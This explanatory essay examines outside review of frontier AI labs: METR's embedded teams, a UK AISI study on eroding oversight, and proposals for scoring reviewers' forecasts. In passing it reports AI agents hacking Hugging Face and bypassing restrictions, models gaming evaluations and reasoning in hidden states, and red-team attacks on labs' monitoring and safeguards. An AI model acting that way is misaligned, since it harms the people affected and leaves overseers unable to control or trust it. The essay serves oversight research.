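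METR is investigating the Claude incidents, but its list of updates contained no findings about them as of November 2026. In August, METR published a brief investigation of the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face.

Some of METR's embedded work produced findings that require less trust. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI. The companies can confirm these vulnerabilities by repeating the attacks. The vulnerabilities show what a misbehaving agent could get away with, but they don't show how often an agent will misbehave.

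### What 25 experts expect to weaken

For *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at UK AISI reviewed the literature, did their own analysis and interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities. They concluded that current methods largely work on today's models but depend on properties that are likely to erode.

Auditors can learn from a model's reasoning because models mostly reason in text. Behavioural tests can reveal unwanted tendencies because models have a limited ability to game them, and probes work because people can interpret some of what a model represents internally. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of the research, mentions more than 20 ways in which oversight could degrade. For example, a new design might let models reason entirely in hidden internal states. Some losses of oversight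 could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track the properties it depends on.

The experts disagreed about whether such designs will become dominant, whether a model's behaviour in honeypots (artificial scenarios that tempt it to misbehave) is meaningful evidence, and whether training a model to be honest will still work after release. Interviews therefore cannot settle whether laboratory findings hold in use.

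UK AISI's later pre-release tests found that several properties useful for monitoring were weakening. This fits the experts' expectations, but it is only weak evidence of their foresight, because models were already getting better at recognising evaluations when the interviews took place and because the same institute produced both pieces of research.

### Criticisms of embedded review

Some critics think the teams are too small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and would treat its findings as pilot results. Others quoted in the article welcome the arrangement, and one says reviewers who can see how a company reached its answers are more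 likely to notice what it overlooked.

In METR's work on monitoring, one person found real vulnerabilities in three weeks, but a search that short could not show that none remained. This suggests that a small team is better placed to find faults than to rule them out, and a "low risk" verdict depends on ruling them out.

Another objection is that the companies take part voluntarily and set the terms. In the Frontier Risk Report pilot, any company could have left without the public knowing, so readers could not tell whether an unfavourable review had been dropped. Companies can also limit what outsiders check. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI found a general way around GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours but could not verify OpenAI's subsequent fix.

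The terms have improved because Anthropic gave up its veto over the embedded team's publications. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, accepts that the company's heavy redactions in November make METR's work harder to check, but argues in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. That is a reasonable argument for withholding the details from the public, but a weaker one for keeping them from a second outside team that would repeat the analysis.

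Reviewers may also depend on the companies they assess. METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges that companies have provided access and free use of their models. Losing that access would hurt even an evaluator with no financial stake. METR criticised Anthropic publicly just before the company's planned stock market listing, which is some evidence of independence. But investors may have welcomed the news that Anthropic's research was speeding up, so this was not a severe test of METR's independence.

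### What a forecast would need to contain

In the Frontier Risk Report, METR predicted that the plausible robustness of rogue deployments would "increase substantially in the coming months", and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. METR did not quantify the increase, and checking the prediction would require another expert judgement, perhaps by the same people.

Anthropic's claims in its August report are also hard to score. For example, Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has discovered. If they do, it could stay hidden and the claim would look correct.

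Catastrophes would be visible, but they are too rare to be a useful test of reviewers' predictions. Suppose one reviewer estimates that each developer has a 1% chance of a catastrophe per year, and another estimates 5%. If five developers go four years without one, the probability of that record is 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82% under the first estimate and 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% under the second. Those twenty developer-years would favour the lower estimate by only 2.3 to 1.

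Reviewers would learn more from forecasts of less serious events that happen often enough to count, such as agents bypassing a restriction. A useful forecast would specify:

- the model, its safeguards and the setting, such as coding agents used by the company's own staff
- the behaviour and the instructions for grading it, which nobody may change afterwards
- the period and the expected rate, with a range
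- what happens to the forecast if the company retrains the model or adds a safeguard
- a matching forecast from equally skilled people who have only public information

The last item is needed to measure what access adds. Suppose the embedded team gives an 80% chance that a new model will bypass restrictions more often than its predecessor, and the outsiders give 60%. If the new model does, the embedded team gets the better Brier score, 0.04 against 0.16 (lower is better). If it doesn't, the outsiders do better, with 0.36 against 0.64. One result could easily be luck, so the teams would need to forecast many behaviours over several releases.

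METR's team at Anthropic cannot see customer data, but it may not need that data to check forecasts about internal use. Anthropic already runs automated monitoring of how its staff use its models, which could show whether the forecasts were right. During their work on acceleration, METR's reviewers also saw Anthropic's numerical forecasts of a future model's metrics.

Confidentiality need not prevent this. Before a model's release, the reviewers could publish a cryptographic hash of their forecast, which is a short code computed from the text. The code would no longer match if anyone altered the text, and it reveals nothing useful about the forecast if the text is suitably prepared. After the forecast period ended, the reviewers could release the forecast, or let an independent scorer read it if the company still objected to publication.
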